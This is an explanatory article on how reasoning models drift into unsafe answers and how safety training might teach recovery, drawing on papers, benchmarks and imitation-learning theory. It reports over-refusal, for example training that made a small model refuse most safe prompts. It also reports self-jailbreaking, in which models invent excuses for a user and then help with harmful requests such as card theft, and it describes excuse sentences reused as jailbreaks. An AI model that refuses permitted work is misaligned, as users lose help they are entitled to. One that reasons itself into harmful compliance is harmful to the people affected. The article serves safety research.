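# Error recovery in step-by-step reasoning and how safety training teaches it

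## Reasoning models and how they are trained to be safe

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. The first widely used reasoning models were the o1 series, which OpenAI (2024) trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and let anyone download it. DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" versions, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on R1's output. These distilled models reason well for their size but are poor at refusing harmful requests, and much of the research on safety training uses them.

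Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and earlier chat models. The models differ in their training, which also creates a new source of errors, since a reasoning trace can begin sensibly, take a small wrong turn and end in a bad answer. Recovery means reaching a safe and suitable final answer after the reasoning has gone wrong, and researchers disagree about how safety training can teach it.

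### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole response is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In a reasoning model, $y$ is the trace followed by the answer.

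Each token the model writes is part of the input to every later token, just as the user's prompt is. Suppose the fifth step of a trace concludes that the user is probably a chemist with a good reason for asking. The sixth step starts from that conclusion. The model cannot delete the fifth step, but it can overrule it in a later one. Reasoning models sometimes do this. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists backtracking and self-correction among the features of a long chain of thought.

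The same property makes prefilling possible. An experimenter places text at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continues as if it had written the text itself. Jiang and colleagues tried two harmless prefills on the distilled models: an empty reasoning trace and a single sentence saying that the request needed little thought. With no prefill, the 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses to 36.4% of the requests in StrongReject, a set of about 310 requests that break usage policies. The one-sentence prefill raised this to 94.2%, and the empty trace raised it to 99.7%. The weights were identical throughout, so the opening text alone made the difference. An empty trace is not a general remedy, because it removes the reasoning that makes the model useful.

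### Harmful compliance, over-refusal and how researchers score them

Harmful compliance is a final answer that gives real help with a harmful request. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a mild example in which a user wants to hold a large event without law enforcement finding out. R1's trace mentions that the methods may be illegal, but the answer then recommends encrypted messaging and invitation-only platforms. As in many borderline cases, a reader might defend the answer, since the trace also mentions the possibility of a protest under a repressive government. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it looks dangerous. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because of the word "kill".

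Five benchmarks recur in this research. Some use jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request to get a model to comply.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| StrongReject | Refusal of plainly harmful requests, on subjects such as violence, deception and hate; researchers often add jailbreaks to them |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests under a standard set of automated attacks |
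| WildJailbreak | Resistance to jailbreaks that language models wrote using tactics from real users' conversations |
| Fortress | Refusal of expert-written requests that threaten national security or public safety, with harmless counterparts to detect over-refusal |
| XSTest | Over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts that look risky and 200 unsafe ones for contrast |

Studies report either a safety score, the share of answers to harmful prompts judged safe, or an attack success rate, the share judged unsafe. Sampling complicates both measures because the same model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 60 StrongReject prompts from the 8B distilled model. They found that 47.7% of the responses were safe, but only 18.3% of the prompts had five safe responses.

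Guard models, separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, do most of the judging because the outputs are usually too long and too numerous for people to judge. Other studies use a judge model, a general language model that scores each answer against written instructions. Jiang and colleagues checked five automatic methods against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, agreed with the human labels 88.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for StrongReject's judge, 80.9% for HarmBench's, 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70.2% for a search for stock refusal phrases.

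Even the best of these figures somewhat overstates how well the method works. The human labellers set aside 88 of the 360 responses because they were unsure about them, so the test left out the hard cases. Jiang and colleagues also used Llama Guard both to choose their training data and to score the resulting models, so neither stage would reveal a blind spot in the classifier. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score from a guard model, so a safety score means little without a measure of over-refusal.

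Safety results also depend on which text the guard model evaluates. When Jiang and colleagues used it to label traces and answers separately, 22.4% of responses to StrongReject and 8.1% of responses to WildJailbreak combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. These responses count as safe only if the evaluation ignores the trace.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers mostly use two methods to change how a finished model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given example texts. For an example response $y^*$ to a prompt $x$, training adjusts the weights to minimise

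$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

which amounts to making each token of the example as probable as possible given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens come from the example and never from the model's own attempts. If every example is an idealised trace, correct from the first step to the last, then the model only ever practises continuing from correct beginnings, and it may learn nothing about recovery. DeepSeek's researchers had a related worry about reasoning in general. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), they remark that human-written training responses often omit explicit reflection and verification.

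Reinforcement learning updates a model using scores for its own attempts. With outcome rewards, the score depends only on the final answer, not on the steps leading to it. For mathematics and code, the score can be simple. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Safety has no comparable set of correct answers, so a guard model or judge model usually has to supply the score, and its errors affect what the model learns.

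DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", its reward compared with the average for the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If a model responds to a harmful prompt four times, properly refusing once (reward 1) and complying three times (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The refusal then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the other responses has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the refusal's tokens more probable and the other responses' tokens less probable. A limit on how far any token's probability can move keeps the update stable, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

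Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage, so when an attempt contains a wrong turn, a correction and then a good answer, the update reinforces the wrong turn along with the correction. Their effects diverge only over many groups, as the same wrong turn appears in failed attempts and the updates from those attempts lower its probability. PPO, an older method, is meant to assign credit more precisely by training a second model to predict the final reward from a partial response. DeepSeek's researchers point out that this is hard for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

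*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a modified GRPO that later safety work also uses. It drops the penalty for straying from the reference copy and makes four further changes:

- It loosens the upper limit on probability increases. Under the usual setting a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, which holds back rare but useful behaviour.
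- It discards groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and samples more prompts to replace them.
- It weights all tokens in a batch equally, so that long responses count for more than they did under GRPO.
- It penalises overlong responses gradually as they near the maximum length.

With these changes, a 32B Qwen model scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 30% with plain GRPO. One of the changes, discarding groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, bears directly on safety. In such a group every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that complies with a harmful request in all sixteen attempts therefore gets no training signal towards refusing it until something produces at least one better attempt.

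### Datasets of idealised traces

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) set the pattern for much later work. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a model harmful and borderline prompts together with the relevant passages of its written safety policy, and collected traces that cited the policy. A reward model with access to the same policy filtered out the poor traces. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining traces, so that it had to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI applied reinforcement learning with the same reward model. It kept the data private, and academic groups began building open equivalents for the distilled R1 models.

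Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain by taking 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, some harmful and some that only looked harmful, and having the 70B distilled model answer each five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe, and chose one of the five at random. This left about 40,000 examples. Fine-tuning the 7B model on them raised its safety score on StrongReject from 36.4% to 53.4% and left its mathematics and coding scores mostly intact. For comparison, they also trained the model on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5. This raised the safety score to 95.2% but cut the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.3% to 14.5%.

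Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, filtered their data far more strictly. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, and removing near-duplicates left 41,000. R1 answered these using a safety policy, and GPT-4o scored each result out of ten for safety, relevance to the policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 for variety. Fine-tuning on this set raised the 7B model's average safety score across four benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3%, while its average on reasoning tests fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. Fine-tuning on the answers without the reasoning traces gave a safety score of 79.2%, so the traces accounted for some of the improvement.

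RealSafe-R1 shows that selecting training examples for refusal can make a model refuse safe requests too. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving R1 written policies, but found that it sometimes reasoned that a harmful request belonged in a more lenient category. They instead told it to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk, and kept only the responses that refused. Training on the remaining 15,000 examples raised the 7B model's refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 35.5% to 98.0%, but also raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 8.4% to 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in such refusals slight, which is hard to reconcile with their own numbers, although the 32B model's rate rose much less, from 4.8% to 18.8%. STAR-1 had a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues reduced it by adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful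 answers. This raised the share of cases without over-refusal from 68.9% to 78.1% but lowered safety by 3.7 points.

All these filters remove failures, and SafeChain's removes a whole prompt if the generating model failed on it even once. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) objected in *UnsafeChain* that this leaves out the cases a model most needs to learn from. They looked for prompts on which the 8B distilled model gave an unsafe response, had GPT-4.1 write a safe one, and kept it if Llama Guard classified it as safe. The full set has 13,604 examples, including some mathematics, coding and factual questions.

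Tomar and colleagues' comparison of UnsafeChain with the earlier datasets is not very decisive. UnsafeChain raised the 7B model's StrongReject score from about 32% to 58%, but 213 of its training prompts came from StrongReject. On JailbreakBench, which supplied none of its training prompts, the score barely moved (52.0% to 52.3%). The older datasets also did much worse in this study than their makers had reported. SafeChain lowered the same model's StrongReject score to 26.5%, and STAR-1 left it at 31%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reported 99%. Tomar and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices for two passes through the data, while Wang and colleagues had adjusted all the weights over five. Tomar and colleagues also cut responses off much earlier than Jiang and colleagues had. Rankings of these datasets evidently depend a good deal on such choices.

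Tomar and colleagues describe their method as teaching models to recover from unsafe outputs. But their instructions to GPT-4.1 contain the user's request and ask for a safe, well-reasoned answer, without including the failed response, so GPT-4.1 was writing a new demonstration instead of correcting a failed one. A model trained on UnsafeChain is trained on harder requests than those in SafeChain, but the traces it learns to copy are still meant to be sound from the first step, with no mistakes to correct.

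## Measurements of reasoning that goes wrong step by step

Drift is a small deviation in a reasoning trace that grows in later steps. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call it the snowball effect in *AdvChain*. They tried to observe it directly before proposing training against it with inserted mistakes and corrections.

### Scoring traces one step at a time

Zhu and colleagues gave harmful requests from WildJailbreak to the 7B distilled model and to the version Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on STAR-1's idealised traces. They split each resulting trace at its blank lines, and GPT-4o scored each step separately from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). Because traces differ in length, they put each step's position on a common scale from 0.1 to 1.0 before averaging. The early steps averaged below 1.5. The scores then climbed, often passing 4 in the final steps.

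They studied over-refusal in the same way, using harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the models had refused. This time GPT-4o scored how helpful each step was, from 1 (refusing or breaking off) to 5 (actively helping). The average began above 4.5 and often fell below 2 in the second half of the trace.

The selection criteria guarantee a slope in both curves. The harmfulness sample includes a trace only if its first steps scored 2 or less and Llama Guard 3 classified the final answer as harmful. The over-refusal sample includes only refusals whose first steps scored at least 4 for helpfulness. A trace that starts safe and ends in a harmful answer has to get worse somewhere, whatever the cause. The samples exclude traces that went wrong and then recovered, as well as traces that started badly. The curves therefore show how certain failures develop, but not how common they are.

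Averaging also hides whether individual traces go wrong through a sudden bad decision or a gradual slide, because both can produce much the same curve. If every trace jumped from 1 to 5 in a single step, and a tenth of the traces jumped in each tenth of their length, the average would still climb smoothly, by 0.4 per tenth.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drift to training that shows models only flawless reasoning. But they describe the same pattern in both models, and the plain distilled model had no such safety training, so identifying the cause would require a different kind of experiment.

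### Giving a model another model's opening

A causal test has to change the reasoning and hold everything else fixed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, ran one as groundwork for RECAP, their method of reinforcement learning from flawed openings. They took the first 200 words of each reasoning trace from the 1.5B distilled model, the least safe of five, and had other models continue from them on the 313 StrongReject prompts. They repeated this with openings from the 32B model, the safest. GPT-4o judged the final answers. The table gives the safety scores, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

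| Model that continues | Its own full trace | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 14.01 | 13.31 (−0.7) | 51.12 (+37.1) |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 35.94 | 20.77 (−15.2) | 63.58 (+27.6) |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 57.83 | 45.05 (−12.8) | 71.24 (+13.4) |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 67.75 | 47.59 (−20.2) | 69.33 (+1.6) |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.20 | 35.14 (−37.1) | 74.44 (+2.2) |
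| Qwen3-4B | 95.21 | 76.68 (−18.5) | 84.35 (−10.9) |

Peng and colleagues summarise these results as a 36.4% fall and a 91.7% rise. Both figures are averages of relative changes across four distilled models, leaving out whichever model supplied the openings. Relative changes get very large when the starting score is low, so the 1.5B model's rise from 14.01 to 51.12 counts as 265%. Without it, the average rise would be about 34%. In points, the two effects are nearly equal. On average, the 1.5B model's openings lowered the other four models' scores by 21 points, and the 32B model's openings raised the other four models' scores by 20 points.

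As a control, the 1.5B and 32B models also continued from their own openings. Their scores hardly changed, so the content of the opening matters much more than prefilling itself.

Whether a model reached a safe answer depended on the model as well as the opening it was given. From the same set of openings, the 1.5B model reached a safe answer 13% of the time and the 14B model 48% of the time. Some of that difference is probably recovery without any special training, although some of the openings may not have gone wrong yet. Larger models did not always do better, since the 32B model reached a safe answer only 35% of the time.

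Qwen3-4B, which has a different training recipe from the distilled models, saw its score fall from 95.21 to 84.35 even when it continued openings written by the safest of them, the 32B model. This suggests that unfamiliar text is somewhat harmful in itself. A simpler possible explanation is that the 32B model's openings were probably less safe than the ones Qwen3-4B would have written, since the 32B model scores only 72.20 by itself.

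A smaller experiment that swapped the models' openings on harmless XSTest prompts favours the simpler explanation. The 32B model gave helpful answers to 97.2% of the prompts and Qwen3-4B to 84.0%, and these rates barely changed when each model continued from its own openings. When each continued from the other's openings, the 32B model's rate fell to 88.0% and Qwen3-4B's rose to 93.2%. The 32B model's openings therefore made Qwen3-4B more helpful on harmless requests as well as less safe on harmful ones, as one would expect if it had picked up a more permissive attitude from the text.

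The effect was weaker in mathematics. On the MATH-500 problems, openings from the 1.5B model lowered the larger models' accuracy by 1 to 7 points. The 1.5B model solves 78% of these problems unaided, so most of its openings probably contained no serious error to recover from. When the 1.5B model was given openings from the 32B model, its accuracy rose to 91%.

Peng and colleagues' experiment shows that the opening of a trace can cause a bad answer, which the stepwise curves could not show. But the opening was long, at 200 words, and another model wrote it, so a model's own reasoning may go wrong differently.

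### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, looked for places where reasoning went wrong in traces that models wrote entirely themselves. They tested nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that developers had trained on subjects such as mathematics and code. These models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of StrongReject prompts, compared with fewer than 5% for the chat models they were built from. The threshold was low, since a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail counted as harmful.

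One of the nine, s1.1-7B, is a Qwen chat model fine-tuned on 1,000 science and puzzle examples. Yong and Bach asked it for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. Its trace describes card theft as a serious crime, then raises the possibility that the user is a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user had mentioned no such job. The answer then supplies a plan. Other traces contain the conclusion that the request is for a story or for research, or a search for a legal exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of excuse a user would normally put in a jailbreak. They found none of the common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in s1.1's training examples.

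The excuses also work on other models. When Yong and Bach added sentences from s1.1-7B's traces to StrongReject prompts, the original Qwen chat model and a model from another family gave harmful answers.

To count these cases, the researchers used GPT-5 to mark any sentence in each trace that made an excuse for helping. On 250 traces they had labelled by hand, 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained such a sentence, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that contained one. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of harmful answers followed at least one excuse.

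Yong and Bach argue that the models still know that the requests are harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model identifies the harm in its trace, and when asked directly, the models they tested labelled 95% to 99% of StrongReject prompts unsafe. Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5's instructions defined self-jailbreaking as a case where the model clearly understands the harm, so the definition partly explains the first figure. Every StrongReject prompt is harmful, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would score 100%.

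Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found an even higher share of such cases. They gave models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and used Llama Guard to find the harmful answers. A larger Qwen model then checked whether the tested model had identified the risk early in each trace. The tested models had done so in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and DeepSeek-R1 had done so in 93.7% of its cases.

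The two studies' results differ mostly because they count different things. Mao and colleagues include every case in which the model identifies the risk in its trace but still gives a harmful answer. In 57% to 59% of their cases, the model concludes that a warning or disclaimer will be enough. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterprets the user's purpose as innocent, which is closer to what Yong and Bach measured. That category makes up about 38% of all harmful answers from DeepSeek-R1, well inside Yong and Bach's range.

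The prompts also differ, because Yong and Bach required that the user had not attempted deception, while many WildJailbreak prompts include a cover story. In some of Mao and colleagues' cases, the model may therefore have relied on the user's excuse instead of generating its own.

Yong and Bach also suggest that self-jailbreaking explains why Jiang and colleagues found distilled models much safer with an empty trace, but it can explain only part of that result. Even if excuses caused 60% of the 7B distilled model's failures, removing those failures would leave about 25% of its responses unsafe, while the empty trace left almost none.

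### Evidence from inside the model

Yong and Bach then examined s1.1-7B's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. They first looked for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to compliance. To do this they gave the underlying Qwen model opposing instructions, such as always to help or always to refuse, and compared the activations that resulted. They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way, by instructing the model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. For an activation $h_l$ at layer $l$ and a direction $v_l$, the score is

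$$s_l = \frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert},$$

where $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one long vector. A higher score means that the activation lies further along the direction.

On harmful prompts, the Qwen chat model's compliance score in its later layers was strongly negative before the reasoning training and strongly positive after it. So after training, the model was already more inclined to comply before it had written any of its trace.

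Yong and Bach tested the effect of the excuses in 102 cases. They stopped the model at an excuse and regenerated that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as one, keeping all the earlier text the same. The original excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed these scores by −0.2 and 0.1 respectively.

This comparison measured internal scores and not final answers, so the researchers also tested whether changing the scores would change the answer. After an excuse, they added a multiple of the harmfulness direction to the activations at each layer:

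$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha_l v_l.$$

Without this push, about 90% of the answers accurately outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as $\alpha_l$ increased. So after an excuse appears in the trace, a later change in the model's internal state can still make it refuse.

Yong and Bach also plotted the scores sentence by sentence for one trace, in which the user asks how to build a website promoting white supremacy. Ethical objections and excuses appear at five points in the trace, with further doubts in between. The change looks neither sudden nor smooth, though this is only one trace. Most of this internal evidence comes from a single 7B model.

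### Two remedies

Yong and Bach's remedy was to add only 50 of STAR-1's 1,000 examples to s1.1's training data and train the 7B model again from the Qwen chat model. The attack success rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongReject and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, while the model's scores on science and mathematics tests held up. For a Llama model, using all of STAR-1 brought little further improvement on WildJailbreak, which suggests that the examples lacked the right kind of prompts.

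About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the trace. In these cases the reasoning went wrong but the model refused anyway, which counts as recovery. Yet STAR-1 consists of idealised traces, so the model had seen no examples of a mistake being corrected. Yong and Bach attribute the result to a general drop in compliance, which they also found in the activations. Training on flawless reasoning can evidently produce some recovery, even if it does not teach correction as a skill.

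Mao and colleagues instead repair the model's own traces, using a method they call Chain-of-Guardrail. The model first answers a harmful prompt. The method divides the trace into the part that notices the risk, the part that analyses it and the part that decides how to respond. A classifier then identifies the kind of self-jailbreak, if there is one, and the same model rewrites or extends its reasoning in one of two ways:

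- **Safety Recomposition** keeps the part that notices the risk and rewrites the analysis and the decision, so the finished trace contains no mistake.
- **Safety Backtrack** keeps the whole flawed trace and adds a self-check that goes back over the bad decision and corrects it.

Safety Backtrack produces correction examples from on-policy errors, which are mistakes made by the model being trained. The model then writes a safe answer from the repaired trace, and fine-tuning uses the result. To avoid teaching the mistakes, Mao and colleagues compute the usual fine-tuning loss only on the tokens of the self-check and the final answer. The model still reads the flawed reasoning as context, but training does not make it more probable.

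When Mao and colleagues trained on every token instead, the attack success rate rose from 8.0% to 22.4% on WildJailbreak and from 26.8% to 59.8% under PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. Training on a correction example can apparently teach a model the mistake as well as the correction.

Both versions lowered Qwen3-32B's average attack success rate across five safety tests, from 39.8% to 9.9% with Safety Backtrack and 6.1% with Safety Recomposition. Average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 85.8% to 83.6% and 84.9%, respectively. Training on STAR-1 gave an attack success rate of 14.9% and an accuracy of 77.0%. The comparison with STAR-1 is not quite even, because Mao and colleagues started from 15,000 harmful prompts and STAR-1 has 1,000 examples. The main tests also do not measure over-refusal.

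An analysis of Qwen3-32B's activations is consistent with the accuracy results. Mao and colleagues reduced the activations to a few dimensions and drew a boundary between safety prompts and reasoning prompts. Safety Recomposition moved the centre of the safety group about 5.0 units further from the boundary and the reasoning group 0.7 units closer. SafeChain barely moved the safety group and brought the reasoning group 5.3 units closer. The analysis is evidence about side effects on ordinary reasoning, but it shows little about how a model recovers.

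Safety Recomposition, whose finished traces contain no mistake, had a lower average attack success rate than Safety Backtrack on the 14B and 32B models and matched it on the 8B model. Showing the correction in the training traces therefore brought no visible advantage on these tests. But none of the tests started the model from flawed reasoning, where practice in correcting mistakes should help most.

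### How often recent models drift

Most of the figures so far are shares of failures, or come from small models. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from 15 reasoning models, each given about 41,000 prompts. Two judge models scored every trace and every answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, and a score of at least 4 on any principle counted as unsafe. The table shows the share of all prompts for which either the trace or the answer was unsafe and the other was not.

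| Model | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |

Disagreement is much rarer in the large models than in the small distilled ones. Li and colleagues stress that traces were on average more harmful than answers in all 15 models, but the largest gap was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. All these numbers are low partly because many of the prompts carried little risk.

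The table does not measure drift directly. If a trace starts safe, turns harmful and leads to a harmful answer, the trace and the answer both count as unsafe, so the case appears in neither column. A separate set of about 2,000 prompts gives some idea of what the table leaves out. On these, the 7B distilled model produced 354 unsafe traces and 360 unsafe answers, about 18% each. Combined with the 0.84% in the table, this implies that roughly one in twenty of its unsafe traces led to a safe answer.

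That estimate depends heavily on the threshold and the prompts. Jiang and colleagues found the same combination in 22.4% of all responses on StrongReject. Li and colleagues do not report the figures needed for a similar estimate for Gemini, Claude or Kimi, so it is unknown how often those models recover from unsafe reasoning.

Drift can also continue across a conversation. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi collected 450 conversations in which one model repeatedly attacked one of three small reasoning models. In some, the target settled on an unsafe output and repeated it for the rest of the conversation. The paper also describes turns in which the target acknowledges the violation in its trace but still commits it in its answer, much like the self-jailbreaking cases in single responses.

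All of these measurements rely on models to judge reasoning, which is harder than judging answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompt, trace and answer, which three large models labelled by majority vote. It rated the guard models by F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms into one number out of 100, and most did worst on traces. The best scored 86.1 on answers and 84.3 on traces, while Llama Guard 3 8B scored 66.0 and 63.1.

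The guard models were far worse at finding the passage that made a trace unsafe. The best one scored only 14.9 for overlap with the passages that the labelling models had picked. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, since a long trace can contain several passages that justify the same label. The result does not apply directly to the studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Yong and Bach, which used general models rather than guard models to score individual steps. Of the two, only Yong and Bach report checking those step-level judgements against human labels.

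## Why copying flawless reasoning may not teach recovery

Zhu and colleagues attribute drift to training on idealised traces, which provide "no training signals for how to recover from a mistake". A model trained this way occasionally writes a wrong step, and none of its training examples show what to write next. The mistake therefore tends to go uncorrected, and later steps build on it.

Training on flawless reasoning doesn't determine what a model does after a wrong step, so the model might still recover because of something it learned earlier. How much a failure to recover matters depends on how often wrong steps occur and how long the traces are.

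### A two-state model

Suppose a trace is always either on a safe path or off it. Every trace starts on the path. At each step, a trace on the path leaves it with probability $p$, and a trace off the path returns with probability $r$. The expected share of traces off the path after $t$ steps is then

$$x_t = \frac{p}{p+r}\left(1 - (1-p-r)^t\right).$$

If 2% of on-path steps leave the path and none return, the share of reasoning chains that are off the path after 50 steps is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If 30% of off-path steps return, that share settles at $0.02/(0.02+0.30)$, or about 6%, and gets very close to that level within ten steps. The table shows other combinations. All the rates are illustrative.

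| Chance of leaving, per step | Chance of returning, per step | Off the path after 50 steps | Off the path after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 0% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.13% | 0% | 6% | 48% |
| 2% | 5% | 28% | 29% |
| 2% | 30% | 6% | 6% |

A model that never recovers would have to make about fifteen times fewer errors to do as well at 50 steps as a model with a 30% return rate. Even with that lower error rate, almost half its traces would be off the path at 500 steps. Recovery therefore matters most for long traces, like those reasoning models produce.

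### The quadratic bound

Robotics researchers studied the same problem long before reasoning models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty for the policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average chance of choosing a wrong action in the situations the expert gets into. The task has $T$ steps, and each step costs at most 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

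$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, since the probability of at least one is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the number of steps a mistake can affect. After a mistake, the policy may be in a situation the expert never encountered, and it may then incur the maximum loss at every remaining step.

With $T = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most 2.5. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 0.05. Doubling the length to 100 steps raises the bound to 10, but raises the cost of isolated mistakes only to 0.1.

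The bound is a worst case and can be uninformative. With the 2% error rate used above, it allows 50 mistakes in 50 steps, which is the most possible. But quadratic growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen that resembles text generation. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has only its own previous prediction. For 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes, roughly 25 times as many as if each error affected only its own step.

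### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action it would take there.
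4. Add these labels to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can usually get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u = 5$, the main term in the example above falls from 2.5 to 0.25. If a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. A wrong turn in a reasoning trace is repairable as long as only the final answer counts, because the model can still refuse at the end.

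Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more laps of a human expert's driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were similar and included no recoveries from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen.

In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on an expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed what to do when standing right next to one. The policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get free because its training data included situations where it had gotten stuck.

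The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy per letter, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the program's own guesses made up only a small part of its input. A reasoning model's own text can make up most of its input, so the handwriting result probably understates how much the training method matters for reasoning traces.

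Mao and colleagues' Safety Backtrack method adds a self-check to a model's own flawed traces. This resembles a single round of DAgger, except that the model being trained writes the correction instead of a separate expert.

### The car that drifted

Comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, encountered this problem on real roads. Its founder George Hotz recalls in *Imitation Learning* (2023) that its first system used a large set of human driving data to predict a steering angle from a camera image. The car drove for perhaps ten seconds before its errors accumulated and it drifted to one side of the lane.

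Human drivers mostly stay near the centre of the lane, so the data contain few examples of steering back from the edge. A driver who is ten centimetres off centre will usually carry on straight ahead. A model that copies the most likely human action will do the same, so small errors from wind, delay and imprecise steering build up uncorrected.

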